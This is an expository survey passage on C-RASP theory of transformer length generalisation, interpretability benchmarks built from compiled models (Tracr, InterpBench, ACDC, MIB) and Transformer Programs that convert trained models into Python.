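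The researchers also compared program length with another measure of simplicity, the degree of the polynomial needed to express a function. They trained a transformer to tell whether 20 bits were all 1, using data in which the last five bits were always 1. The lowest-degree polynomial that fits these data ignores those five bits, while the one-line RASP-L program checks all 20 bits for a 0. The transformer behaved like the program, with 100 percent accuracy when the 0 was among the last five bits.

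The conjecture is hard to refute because it sets no limit on how long a "short" program can be, and nobody knows how to find the shortest program for a task. When forward addition failed, one could blame either the length of the program or the lack of variety in the data. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that they could not predict how much variety a task needs or how far a model will generalise. RASP-L also had no complete formal definition, so nobody could prove that a task lacks a program.

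### From a conjecture to a theorem

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, the language based on counting earlier positions, and added two kinds of positional information. A periodic test checks properties such as whether a position is even. A local relation restricts a count to positions at a fixed distance. For example, a program can read the previous letter by restricting the count to the position immediately before.

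The theorem concerns an idealised learner. For each length $n$, the learner considers all transformers with room for $n$ tokens that match the target function $f$ on every input of length up to $n/2$. It then picks one, $T_n$, that is nearly as simple as possible:

$$\mathcal{R}(T_n) \le \frac{1}{n} + \inf_T \mathcal{R}(T).$$

The penalty $\mathcal{R}$ sums the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. It also penalizes attention that depends only on position, which discourages heads from linking distant positions that never occurred together in training. Huang and colleagues proved that if $f$ has a C-RASP program with periodic tests and local relations, then from some length $N_0$ onwards, every $T_n$ is correct on all inputs up to length $n$, twice the length it was fitted to.

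In the proof, a program for $f$ gives a transformer whose penalty stays below a fixed limit at every length, so the learner never needs to pick a transformer above that limit. Transformers below the limit can carry out only finitely many different algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes its first mistake at some length. Because there are only finitely many of these lengths, the training inputs can be made longer than all of them, and then only correct algorithms remain.

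The researchers also proved that some tasks have no C-RASP program. Suppose Alice sees the first half of a string and Bob sees the second. For the class of transformers in the theorem, which includes every C-RASP program, Alice can tell Bob all he needs to work out the output in about $C \log N$ bits, where $N$ is the length of her half and $C$ is fixed. That is roughly enough for a few counts, and it distinguishes about $N^C$ cases. But there are $2^N$ possible halves made of two letters, so for large $N$ two different halves must produce the same message, and Bob cannot check whether his half is a copy of hers. This rules out copying arbitrary strings, and a similar argument rules out adding numbers of any length. Parity also has no program, and neither does the flip-flop language, in which the model must report the last symbol that wasn't a filler. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?*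 (2025) cites the flip-flop result as the reason transformers keep making occasional errors on flip-flop tasks.

To test the theory, Huang and colleagues trained transformers on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, using inputs of length up to 50. They found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. They chose model settings partly by performance on lengths up to 100, so only lengths 101 to 150 provided an independent test. Models generalised where a program existed and failed where none did. Measures from circuit complexity predicted the results much less well.

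Yang and colleagues, whose algorithm decides whether plain C-RASP can express a given regular language, ran a larger test on 125 regular languages. They again trained models on lengths up to 50, but tested them on lengths up to 500. Accuracy stayed almost perfect for languages in C-RASP and collapsed soon after length 50 for the others.

A small change to a language can determine whether transformers generalise on it. They generalise on the language made of the blocks ab and bbaa, repeated in any order, but not on the one made of ab and aabb. A C-RASP program can track how many more a's than b's it has seen. In the first language, this difference is −1 exactly twice in each bbaa block and never in an ab block, so counting the times it reaches −1 shows which half of the block the program is in. In the second, the difference is 1 in both kinds of block, so the program would need to look at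 the previous letter to know what may come next, and plain C-RASP can't do that.

The failures in this experiment are convincing because they came after an extensive search for models that would succeed. For each language, the researchers searched over model sizes, picked the settings that did best on the longest inputs, tried up to 1,000 random starting points to get five models with perfect accuracy at the training lengths, and plotted the best of the five. The successes are weaker evidence, since they show that training can find a general solution but not that it usually does.

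### How long must the training inputs be?

Huang and colleagues proved that a sufficient training length exists, but did not determine how large it is. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first bounds on that length, for models with one or two layers. They proved that a model generalises once its behaviour on shorter inputs from training can simulate its behaviour on long ones.

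*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that knows an upper limit on the size of the target program and sees every string up to some length, correctly labelled. The paper proves that no algorithm can use the size limit to compute a length that is enough for the learner to generalize to all longer strings, even for C-RASP programs that nest counts only two deep.

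The proof first considers a simpler question, whether a given program accepts any string at all. C-RASP programs can encode equations by using the number of x's in a string as the value of the variable x. The equation $x + y = z$ becomes a program that accepts a string if the number of x's plus the number of y's equals the number of z's. Multiplication can also be encoded, with a more elaborate program. A system of equations then has a solution in whole numbers exactly when the combined program accepts some string. Matiyasevich's answer to Hilbert's tenth problem showed that no algorithm can decide whether such equations have solutions, so none can decide whether a C-RASP program accepts any string. A computable length bound therefore cannot exist, because an algorithm could then decide this by running the program on every string up to that length and checking whether it ever differs from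 a program that rejects everything.

This is consistent with the earlier theorem because each task still has some sufficient length, even though no general method can calculate it. The result is also about the worst case. For programs that don't nest counts, such as checking whether a string has more a's than b's, Chen and colleagues had already proved that a modest length is enough. The result still matters for real training, which is messier than the proof assumes, because Yang and colleagues gave the learner every advantage and limited data should only make learning harder.

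A computable bound on string length does exist for transformers that round every number to a fixed precision, including inside attention. The bound is exponential in the size of the program, and some programs need strings that long. This rounding makes the models weaker, so they can't compare the number of a's and b's in a string.

The number of training examples matters as well as their length. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues studied a learner called Guess and Check, which repeatedly draws random weights until they fit all the training data. They proved that, for a fixed C-RASP program, the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the network's depth times its width. A standard argument gives depth times width squared. A small program leaves most of a large network's weights free, so many different draws implement it. They ran no experiments, and their bound covers only test inputs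 from the same distribution as the training inputs.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, combined the two quantities for fixed-precision transformers without position embeddings. As such a transformer reads, it passes through a series of states and never returns to one it has left. The same is true of an automaton that compares the learner with the target. If this automaton changes state at most $C$ times, then strings shorter than $C$ may never reveal a disagreement. With an alphabet of $s$ letters and $N$ random training strings of up to $K$ letters, the error on longer strings is at most

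$$\frac{\rho B}{N \cdot a_C(K)}, \qquad a_C(K) = \Pr\big(\mathrm{Bin}(K, 1/s) \ge C\big),$$

where $B$ grows with the sizes of the target and the learner, $\rho = s/(s-1)$, and $a_C(K)$ is the chance of at least $C$ successes in $K$ tries that each succeed with probability $1/s$. With two letters and $C = 10$, this chance is 1 in 1,024 at $K = 10$ and 59 percent at $K = 20$. Doubling the training length therefore cuts the number of examples needed about 600-fold.

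The reason is clear in one of their test tasks, where the model must detect when a string has included all 15 letters of an alphabet. Only about three in a million random strings of length 15 include them all, and a random string needs about 50 letters on average to do so. Henry and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on this and two other families of tasks, then tested them on strings five times as long as the training strings. Using longer training strings often helped more than adding more short ones, and more complex targets needed both longer strings and more of them. The size of the learner mattered less than the bounds suggest. The constants in the bounds are so large that the bounds can't yet be used to choose a realistic training length for a particular model.

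### Checking plans and growing vocabularies

Researchers have also used C-RASP to make predictions about a less artificial task. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) asked whether a transformer trained on short plans can check long ones. A plan is a list of actions, and it is valid if each action is possible when its turn comes and the last one leaves the world in the goal state.

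The answer depends on what actions can do. Suppose the actions add a red ball to a bag or remove it. If a plan may add the ball only when it is absent and remove it only when it is present, then additions and removals alternate, and comparing their counts shows whether the ball is in the bag. If redundant actions are allowed, the counts are not enough. "Add, add, remove" and "add, remove, add" have the same counts, but the first leaves the bag empty and the second leaves the ball in it. The checker has to find which action came last, which is the flip-flop problem. If the effect of an action can depend on the current state, as when pressing a switch turns a light on or off, the task can include computing parity.

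Sarrof and colleagues proved that C-RASP with positional information can check plans when every action changes everything it lists as an effect, or when actions only make things true. They also constructed planning problems without these restrictions that it can't check. Their experiments on several planning domains agreed with the theory.

Longer plans often involve more objects, including some whose names never occurred in training. C-RASP assumes a fixed alphabet, so the researchers extended it to C\*-RASP, which splits the alphabet into a fixed set of names for actions and properties and an unlimited set of names for objects. A program can test whether two object names match but can't treat a particular name as special. The researchers proved a theorem like Huang and colleagues' for inputs that grow in both length and vocabulary, and the same kinds of plan can still be checked.

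Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, applied both languages to models that write out intermediate steps. Such a model can in principle simulate any computer, but they proved that with a fixed alphabet, the guarantee of length generalization extends only to problems in TC⁰, the class that bounds what transformers can do without intermediate steps. The obstacles are copying long strings and finding the latest value of something that has changed.

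One method for helping transformers solve longer problems uses C\*-RASP. The model gives each memory cell a unique label and records each change as an old value and a new one, so that counting the changes recovers the current value. The labels generalise the index hints that Zhou and colleagues used for addition, which gives a theoretical reason why those hints work. In experiments on parity, Boolean formulas and permutations, transformers trained from scratch failed on longer problems when they used ordinary intermediate steps, but did better when they used labels and recorded changes.

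### Where the predictions go wrong

Most of these tests came from researchers who were developing the theory. In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues compared plain C-RASP with six other theories on 19 tasks, including some for which the theories' predictions differ. To test length generalization, they trained on sizes up to 32 and tested up to 256, using 27 combinations of model size and position encoding with five random seeds each. A task counted as easy if at least one model stayed above 90 percent at every size. The table shows how many outcomes three of the theories predicted correctly. The last column, calculated from their results, shows the score for predicting that every task is hard.

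| Test | Tasks | C-RASP | Star-free languages | TC⁰ | "Always hard" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs of the training size | 19 | 16 | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| Longer inputs | 16 | 13 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Pretrained language models | 17 | 12 | 11 | 4 | 15 |

C-RASP had the best score of the seven theories on all three tests. For small transformers, it clearly beat a baseline that always makes the same guess. For pretrained language models answering without intermediate reasoning, it did worse than that baseline, so its agreement with those models is not evidence for the theory.

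In two of its three errors on longer inputs, models failed to generalise on tasks that have programs: checking brackets nested to a limited depth, with one type of bracket and with two. This seems to conflict with the results on 125 regular languages, though that study searched far more random starting points and trained its models to report the automaton's state at every step. In the third error, models solved the one-step form of the induction task, contrary to C-RASP's prediction, but failed when the task chained two or three steps.

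A correct prediction can also have the wrong explanation. Parity has no C-RASP program, and the models failed at it. On eight-bit inputs, with 65,536 training examples, they got between 50 and 59 percent of those examples right. A transformer could easily represent parity on eight bits, so the obstacle must be in the training. Altabaa and colleagues think a different theory comes closer to the cause, in which functions whose output changes when almost any input bit flips correspond to narrow, isolated solutions that training has trouble finding.

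This is part of a wider objection that the learner in Huang and colleagues' theorem is nothing like gradient descent. It is given every input up to a certain length, fits them all perfectly, and minimises a penalty that nobody uses in practice. Huang and colleagues reply that guarantees for gradient descent are notoriously hard to prove, and that standard learning theory assumes training and test inputs come from the same distribution, which rules out longer test inputs. They also argue that the penalty is less artificial than it looks, because in wide networks the usual random starting weights already keep the position term small. Guess and Check also tries to get closer to real training, by favouring solutions that take up a large share of the possible weights. Henry and colleagues call it an imperfect proxy, and in their experiments they kept only the runs that reached perfect training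 accuracy.

The theorem is also weaker about failure than about success. Huang and colleagues could show only that transformers will fail at a task without a program if the test inputs are long enough compared with the training inputs. They didn't prove that this happens at twice the training length.

Another objection is that any measure of simplicity depends on which operations the language provides. Zhou and colleagues conceded that some of RASP-L's restrictions seem contrived, and that one transformer layer can sometimes compute what takes several lines of code. C-RASP avoids part of the problem because the theorem depends only on whether a program of any length exists, which one can prove or disprove. Program size affects only the bounds on training length and examples.

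Whether C-RASP has a program for a task also depends on which operations it includes. Plain C-RASP has no program for the one-step induction task, but after adding a local relation, Huang and colleagues wrote programs for versions of induction, such as listing every letter that has followed the current one. Position encoding made a similar difference in Altabaa and colleagues' experiments, where models with relative encodings succeeded on one-step induction, and only models with no position encoding succeeded on brackets nested to any depth. Anyone using C-RASP to predict what a transformer will learn therefore has to choose the version that fits the model's position encoding.

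## Can models with known programs test interpretability methods?

Researchers can train a transformer to check a prediction about what it will learn. An explanation of how a trained model works is harder to check, because nobody knows the true mechanism to compare it with.

A circuit that researchers have found in a trained model may be an unreliable standard for testing interpretability methods. Given a sentence about John and Mary at a store that breaks off after "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 Small predicts "John". Wang and colleagues traced this ability, called indirect object identification, to a circuit of attention heads, and others have since used that circuit to judge automatic methods. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) measured how much each part of the model matters by replacing that part's output with its output on another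 prompt. Some parts outside the circuit mattered more than some parts inside it. Replacing the output of the first MLP, which Wang and colleagues had not studied, changed the answer 99.9 percent of the time. A method that reports this MLP would score lower against the published circuit, although the model clearly depends on it.

Lindner and colleagues say that developing interpretability methods without testing them on models we already understand is like inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape. Models that Tracr compiles from RASP programs can be used for such tests, because researchers can compare a method's explanation of a model with the program it was compiled from.

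### Scoring a circuit edge by edge

The compiled model for `frac_prevs`, which computes the share of x's so far, has six parts: the embedding, an attention layer and an MLP in each of its two layers, and the output. Each part can read from any earlier part, which makes 15 possible connections, or edges. The program uses four of them:

- embedding to MLP 1, which reads the token to compute `is_x`
- embedding to attention 2, which reads the positions and the BOS marker
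- MLP 1 to attention 2, which averages `is_x`
- attention 2 to the output

If a method reports the first, third and fourth of these, plus an edge from attention 2 to MLP 2, it finds 3 of the 4 true edges (75 percent) and wrongly includes 1 of the 11 false ones (9 percent). Most methods have a setting that controls how many edges they keep. Plotting the two percentages against each other at each value of this setting gives a curve, and the area under it is the method's score. A perfect method scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.5.

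In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) used this score to test their algorithm, ACDC. It starts with all the edges and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the information flowing there with what would flow on a different, "corrupted" input. If the model's output gets worse by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge.

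They tested ACDC on two compiled models, one for `frac_prevs` and one for reversing a list. The models' graphs were more detailed than the one above, with 10 and 15 true edges. They also used three circuits that people had found in trained language models as answer keys, but warned that these were not fully reliable.

The compiled models exposed a problem with corrupted inputs, which change the tokens but not their positions. Replacing purely positional information has no effect, so ACDC deletes edges that the program needs. In the example above, it could delete the edge from the embedding to attention 2. Conmy and colleagues therefore randomised the position embeddings in the corrupted inputs.

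ACDC still did poorly, scoring 0.68 on `frac_prevs` and 0.20 on reversing. An older method that ranks parts by their gradients scored 0.68 and 0.58. (The paper's text lists reversing among the tasks where ACDC did best, but its table of scores contradicts this.) When the researchers replaced activations with zeros instead, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly, probably because the unused parts of a compiled model already output zeros, so replacing those outputs changes nothing.

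On the trained language models, using zeros lowered ACDC's scores, for example from 0.87 to 0.54 on indirect object identification. Tuning ACDC on compiled models alone would therefore have led to the wrong setting for trained ones.

Known mechanisms can also show why a method fails. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer model by hand in which two heads each output 1 and the MLP checks whether at least one of them did. Both heads are part of the mechanism, but ACDC finds only one. Deleting the first head's edge doesn't change the output while the second head's edge remains, so ACDC deletes the first and then has to keep the second. Trained models may well contain such backups, and without a known mechanism for comparison, nobody would notice that ACDC had missed a head.

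### A larger set of programs

Two programs are not enough to compare methods, but writing RASP by hand is slow. *TracrBench* therefore used language models to write as many of its 121 programs as they could, and the researchers wrote the rest. Larger sets of randomly generated programs exist for training decompilers, but those programs seldom correspond to realistic algorithms.

A program counted as correct only if it passed five checks. It had to run without errors, give the same outputs as a Python version on 1,000 inputs, pass Tracr's validator, and compile into weights. The compiled transformer then had to give the right answers on the same 1,000 inputs.

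GPT-4-turbo wrote 57 of 101 RASP programs correctly, with 20 example programs in its prompt and five attempts at each task. It solved 96 percent of the same tasks in Python. Most of the programs it got right in RASP were easy, and *TracrBench* suggests that the models had seen little RASP in training. These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do much better.

Some of the programs test interpretability methods more than others. Most use around six RASP operations, though the longest uses 43. Many apply a function such as a cosine or a factorial to each number separately. These programs move no information between positions, so they contain little for a circuit-finding method to identify.

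### How compiled models differ from trained ones

The main objection to these tests is that compiled models are very unlike trained ones. They keep every variable separate and lack layer normalisation, and most of their weights and activations are exactly zero. Their variables also line up with the coordinates of the residual stream, so a person can read them off directly.

For one weight matrix of the `frac_prevs` model, Gupta and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 6.87 between the compiled weights and those of a model trained in the ordinary way. The KL divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical.

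Some of this is easy to fix. Lindner and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream would hide the variables from anyone reading individual coordinates. Their compression method goes further by creating superposition, but it can change the algorithm, as it did for sorting. Gupta and colleagues note that the method also leaves the unused parts of the model at zero.

### Training a model to follow a known program

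For InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues trained new transformers to work the same way as compiled ones. Their method builds on interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. An interchange intervention runs a model on one input, the base, but replaces the activations of one part of the model with those it would have on another input, the source.

For example, the compiled model for `frac_prevs` normally outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 on the base "xacx". Replacing the first MLP's activations with those from the source "axxa" changes `is_x` to 0, 1, 1, 0, and the model then outputs 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. Training rewards the new transformer for giving the same altered output when the activations of its matching MLP are replaced in the same way. It can do so only if that MLP carries the information that the program assigns to it.

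This leaves a loophole. The new transformers have up to four heads per layer, while most compiled ones have one or two, and the original method never intervenes on the spare heads. They can therefore end up doing part of the work. Gupta and colleagues closed the loophole with a second penalty, which applies when an intervention on a spare part changes the answer. Apart from weighting factors, the full loss is

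$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{loss}\big(C_{v \leftarrow s}(b),\, T_{v' \leftarrow s}(b)\big) + \mathrm{loss}\big(y_b,\, T_{u \leftarrow s}(b)\big) + \mathrm{loss}\big(y_b,\, T(b)\big).$$

Here $C$ is the compiled model, $T$ the new transformer, $b$ the base, $s$ the source and $y_b$ the correct answer for the base. The arrow means that a part gets its activations from the source. Part $v$ of $C$ corresponds to part $v'$ of $T$, and $u$ is a spare part. The last term rewards correct answers when there is no intervention.

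The collection contains 86 models. The answer key for 85 of them is a Tracr program, and 59 of those programs come from *TracrBench*. The remaining model follows a simplified version of the circuit for indirect object identification. Training one model usually took one to eight hours on a single GPU.

### Do the trained models really follow their programs?

Gupta and colleagues checked 16 of the Tracr-based models in detail. All of them matched their compiled versions on every intervention in the validation data. Interventions on parts outside the circuit almost never changed the answer, but they often did in models trained without the second penalty.

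These checks use the same kind of intervention as the training, so Gupta and colleagues also tried two others. Replacing a single part outside the circuit with its average activation had almost no effect, but replacing it with zeros sometimes changed the answer. In one model, half of the parts outside the circuit changed the answer at least 75 percent of the time when each was replaced with zeros. They concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, but add that many researchers consider replacing activations with zeros an unreliable test.

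A harder test replaced everything outside the circuit with averages at once. The 14 models that output categories kept between 63 and 100 percent accuracy. The two that output numbers did worse. The `frac_prevs` model's output was never within 0.05 of the original. It was within 0.25 in 84 percent of cases, but that is a large error for a share between 0 and 1. Replacing many parts at once can push a model into states it never normally enters, so these results don't prove the answer keys wrong. However, the training had intervened on only one spare part at a time, so spare parts could still substitute for one another. To discourage this, Gupta and colleagues intervened on a random half of the spare parts together when training the 69 models they added later.

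The new models look more like ordinary ones. For the same `frac_prevs` matrix, the divergence from the ordinary model's weights fell from 6.87 to 0.16. The researchers also ran ACDC on all three kinds of model and measured each model's accuracy without the parts that ACDC rejected. Across different thresholds, the accuracy of the InterpBench models correlated at 0.80 with that of the ordinary models, compared with 0.57 for the compiled ones.

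### How the methods ranked

Gupta and colleagues then scored five methods on the 16 models, using the area under the curve for edges. The last column gives the probability that ACDC's score on one randomly chosen model is higher than the other method's score on another, counting ties as half.

| Method | How it finds edges | p-value against ACDC | Probability that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
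| ACDC | intervenes on one edge at a time | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | estimates all effects from averaged gradients | 0.099 | 0.56 |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | learns which edges to keep | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| Subnetwork probing on nodes | learns which parts to keep | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Edge attribution patching | estimates all effects from a single gradient | 0.00006 | 0.91 |

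ACDC clearly beat the last two methods. An earlier comparison by Conmy and colleagues, which relied mostly on circuits found by people, showed no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing on nodes. Part of the new gap may come from the scoring, which counts an edge as found whenever a method keeps the parts at both ends. ACDC's probability of 0.54 against subnetwork probing on edges is below 0.56, the threshold Gupta and colleagues use for a small effect, though they describe ACDC as substantially better.

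The poor result for plain edge attribution patching may reflect the benchmark more than the method. The method depends on gradients, which are very small in the InterpBench models, possibly because the researchers trained those models until they made no errors. Conmy and colleagues mention follow-up work in which gradient estimates on edges were very effective. A ranking on InterpBench therefore needs confirming on other models before anyone uses it to choose a method for a language model.

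The InterpBench models are also tiny, and each carries out only one algorithm. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues did not use them to test sparse autoencoders, which are meant to find many features in superposition.

### Scoring without an answer key

Benchmarks that use real language models need another way to score circuits. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, has one track for finding circuits and another for finding the variables a model computes, each with a public leaderboard. It scores circuits by how well they reproduce the full model's behaviour on a task without the rest of the model (their faithfulness), averaged over a range of circuit sizes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on this benchmark. Combining several methods and filtering out parts whose contribution was unstable both worked particularly well.

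Faithfulness can be measured without knowing the true mechanism, but it is not the same as correctness. The circuit for InterpBench's `frac_prevs` model is correct according to the answer key, yet under the averaging test it reproduced none of the model's outputs to within 0.05. Models with known programs are therefore useful for testing the scores as well as the methods.

### Two programs with identical outputs

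Two models can give the same outputs but compute them differently. In *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, Lžičař (2026) used Tracr to compile two programs into models that mark every b that comes right after an a. On "aabb", both return F, F, T, F. The direct program applies a single rule to the previous and current tokens together. The decomposed program first checks separately whether the previous token is a and whether the current token is b, then combines the results. The two models agree at all 98 positions of the 30 possible strings of up to four letters, so their outputs can't show which program a model is running.

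The experiment tested whether a method could recognise the right variables inside each model, not whether it could tell the two models apart. At four intermediate steps, one in the direct program and three in the decomposed one, the compiler stores a variable along two known directions in the residual stream. Lžičař removed each pair of directions, which changed 17 of the 98 outputs, and recorded the effect. He then took candidate pairs of directions, calculated how small changes along each would affect the output, and fitted a combination of those effects to the recorded one. He used three quarters of the strings for the fit and tested it on the rest.

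The correct pair predicted the effect almost perfectly at all four steps. Pairs that belonged to the wrong variables had errors of at least 67 percent. A wrong pair can still come close, since the best of 500 random pairs at each step had an error of between 1 and 6 percent.

The method stopped working when Lžičař changed the setting. At the final output of each program, all 500 random pairs did as well as the correct one. When he allowed the two directions in a pair to mix freely, nearly all the random pairs also did as well as the correct one at three of the four intermediate steps. The effect to be explained also came from the compiler's information, which nobody has for a trained model. The study therefore shows that interventions can separate a right hypothesis from wrong ones under certain conditions, but somebody has to supply the hypothesis.

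### A minimum bar

Lindner and colleagues ask researchers to treat tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement, not full validation of a method. Compiled models will always be simpler than trained ones, and they fit people's existing ideas about how transformers work. A method can therefore pass by exploiting something that trained models lack, as ACDC probably did when it replaced activations with zeros.

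Lindner and colleagues also mention the opposite possibility, that a method might fail on compiled models because it relies on features found only in real ones. *TracrBench* assumes instead that any method able to interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones. If Lindner and colleagues are right to leave the possibility open, a failure on a compiled model should be investigated but doesn't always justify rejecting the method.

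## Can a transformer be trained so that it converts into code?

The InterpBench models follow programs that existed before training began. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) instead trained transformers only on examples of a task, with no program to follow, and restricted the architecture so that the trained model could be converted automatically into Python. They call such a model a Transformer Program. The method can't convert an existing model, because the restrictions have to be in place from the start of training.

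### Named variables and learned rules

The first restriction is that every variable has its own block of dimensions in the residual stream, as in Tracr's models. The basic variables are all categorical and have the same number of possible values, $k$, so each block holds $k$ numbers, one of which is 1. The stream starts with two variables, `tokens` and `positions`, and each attention head appends a new variable instead of adding its output to the existing numbers. A model with two layers and one head per layer ends up with four variables, which take 40 dimensions if $k$ is 10.

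A head in a Transformer Program reads exactly one variable each for its query, key and value, whereas an ordinary head can read any mixture of the stream through its query, key and value matrices. Three gates, one for each role, select the variables. Each gate is a list with one entry per variable, in which the selected variable's entry is 1 and the rest are 0. If the variables are `tokens` and `positions`, in that order, a query gate of (0, 1) makes the head use `positions` for its queries.

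The head also learns which queries match which keys. It stores this rule in a predicate matrix, a $k \times k$ table of zeros and ones with a single 1 in each row. The row stands for a query value, and the 1 marks the only key value that it matches. The attention scores are

$$S = (xW_Q)\, W_{\text{predicate}}\, (xW_K)^\top ,$$

where $x$ contains the stream vectors of all positions, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that the gates define. $S_{ij}$ is 1 if position $j$ has the key value that matches the query value at position $i$, and 0 otherwise.

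Hard attention then picks a single position, which is the closest match or, if nothing matches, the first token, BOS. The head copies its value variable from that position, so the output is categorical again.

Counting requires information from several positions at once, so Friedman and colleagues added a second kind of head, the numerical head, which adds up a variable's values at all matching positions. The stream includes a numerical variable, `ones`, that equals 1 everywhere. Summing `ones` gives the number of matches, which is RASP's `selector_width`. The sums are whole numbers with a known maximum, so one can list every input that a later component could receive.

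Each MLP reads two variables and writes one categorical variable. It is a small neural network during training, and afterwards a script runs it on every possible pair of inputs and records the results in a lookup table, which has 64 entries if $k$ is 8. In a program for two types of bracket, for example, one MLP reads the current and previous tokens and outputs an arbitrary value, 13, for the mismatched pairs "(}" and "{)". A head in the next layer attends to positions with this value and copies it to later positions, marking the string as invalid there.

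The final step is continuous. A linear classifier gives every value of every variable a weight for each possible answer, adds up the weights and picks the answer with the highest total. Friedman and colleagues describe the whole model as a discrete feature extractor followed by a continuous feature classifier. A reader therefore needs the table of classifier weights as well as the Python code to work out the answer.

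### Training a model to make discrete choices

Gradient descent works by changing numbers in small steps, but a gate can't move from `tokens` to `positions` in small steps. Friedman and colleagues therefore trained a probability distribution over the options. For every gate and every row of a predicate matrix, the model stores a score $\phi_i$ for each option $i$. At each training step, it adds random noise $g_i$ to the scores and computes

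$$y_i = \frac{e^{(\phi_i + g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\phi_j + g_j)/\tau}} .$$

This is called the Gumbel-Softmax, after the distribution that the noise comes from, and $\tau$ is the temperature. Suppose the noisy scores are 2 for `tokens` and 1 for `positions`. At a temperature of 3, the gate is 58 percent `tokens` and 42 percent `positions`, so the head reads a blend and training can adjust both scores. At 0.01, the gate is effectively all `tokens`. The noise sometimes raises a lower-scoring option above the others, so training keeps testing it.

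Friedman and colleagues lowered the temperature from 3 to 0.01 over 250 passes through the data. They then kept only the most probable option for each choice and translated the result into Python. Each predicate matrix becomes a function made of `if` statements, and each MLP becomes a lookup table. The translation merges branches that give the same result and removes those that can never run. The Python program computes the same function as the discrete network, and a programmer can step through it with an ordinary debugger.

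### An induction head in Python

In the simplest example, letters and numbers alternate, and the model has to predict the number after each letter. If the letter has occurred before, the answer is the number that followed it then, so a1b2b2a should give 1. If the letter is new, the answer is "unknown". There are four letters and four numbers, and an input has at most 10 tokens including BOS. Friedman and colleagues used a model with two layers, one categorical head in each layer, a causal mask and no MLPs.

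The best of five trained models made no errors on the test set. Its code, shortened and with simpler names, works like this:

```
def rule_1(query, key):
    if query == 2: return key == 1
    if query == 3: return key == 2
    if query == 4: return key == 3
    ...
head_1 = aggregate(select_closest(positions, positions, rule_1), tokens)

def rule_2(query, key):
    if query == "a": return key == "a"
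    if query == "b": return key == "b"
    ...
head_2 = aggregate(select_closest(head_1, tokens, rule_2), tokens)
```

The first head uses positions as queries and keys, and copies the previous token. The second uses the current token as its query and the first head's output as its key. On a1b2b2a, they produce these values:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
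| `tokens` | BOS | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| `head_1` | BOS | BOS | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |
| `head_2` | BOS | BOS | BOS | BOS | BOS | 2 | BOS | 1 |

At position 7, the second head attends to an earlier position where `head_1` is "a". Position 2 is the only one, so the head copies the 1 from there. At position 3, the letter b is new, so no earlier position matches and the head defaults to BOS, which the classifier turns into "unknown".

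This is the induction head that Elhage and colleagues found by multiplying out weight matrices, but here it can be read from the code. The result is more a demonstration than a test, because the model had exactly the two heads that the mechanism needs. The code is also less general than the mechanism. Instead of a rule for "the previous position", it has a list of positions, so it couldn't handle longer inputs. The list also contains an exception, in which position 9 reads from position 0 instead of position 8. This does no harm because position 9 is the last one, and no later position needs its output.

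### Accuracy on algorithmic tasks

Friedman and colleagues then trained Transformer Programs on Weiss and colleagues' tasks, at a much smaller scale than the original experiments. Inputs had up to 16 tokens for the bracket tasks and up to 8 for the others, with at most 8 different tokens. The table shows the best model for each task, with the number of heads per layer and the line count of the shortened program.

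| Task | Layers, heads | Output tokens correct (%) | Lines of Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 3, 8 | 99.79 | 713 |
| Histogram | 1, 4 | 100 | 160 |
| Double histogram | 3, 4 | 98.40 | 423 |
| Sort | 3, 8 | 99.83 | 635 |
| Most frequent | 3, 8 | 75.69 | 666 |
| Dyck-1 | 3, 8 | 99.30 | 892 |
| Dyck-2 | 3, 4 | 99.09 | 733 |

Five of the seven programs got more than 99 percent of output tokens right, but they are far larger than the programs people write. Reversing a sequence takes two lines of RASP and a transformer with two layers and one head per layer, while the learned program for the same task has 713 lines and 24 heads.

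The programs also don't necessarily use the method a person would choose, such as counting open brackets. When Friedman and colleagues removed the numerical heads and numerical MLPs, accuracy on both bracket tasks stayed above 99 percent. Accuracy on the double histogram task, which requires counting, fell from 98.4 to 55.9 percent.

To study sorting more closely, they used a smaller model, with two layers and four heads per layer, that still got more than 99 percent right. Its code runs to about 300 lines, not including the classifier weights. Unlike Weiss and colleagues' sorting program, it combines many rules of thumb. For example, one head looks for a 1 from positions 1 and 2, and for a 4 from positions 3 to 6. If it finds the number, the classifier becomes more likely to output that number at those positions. This is sensible, because a 1 tends to come early in a sorted list of small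 numbers, but it doesn't determine exactly where the 1 belongs. The program gets the correct output by adding up many such hints.

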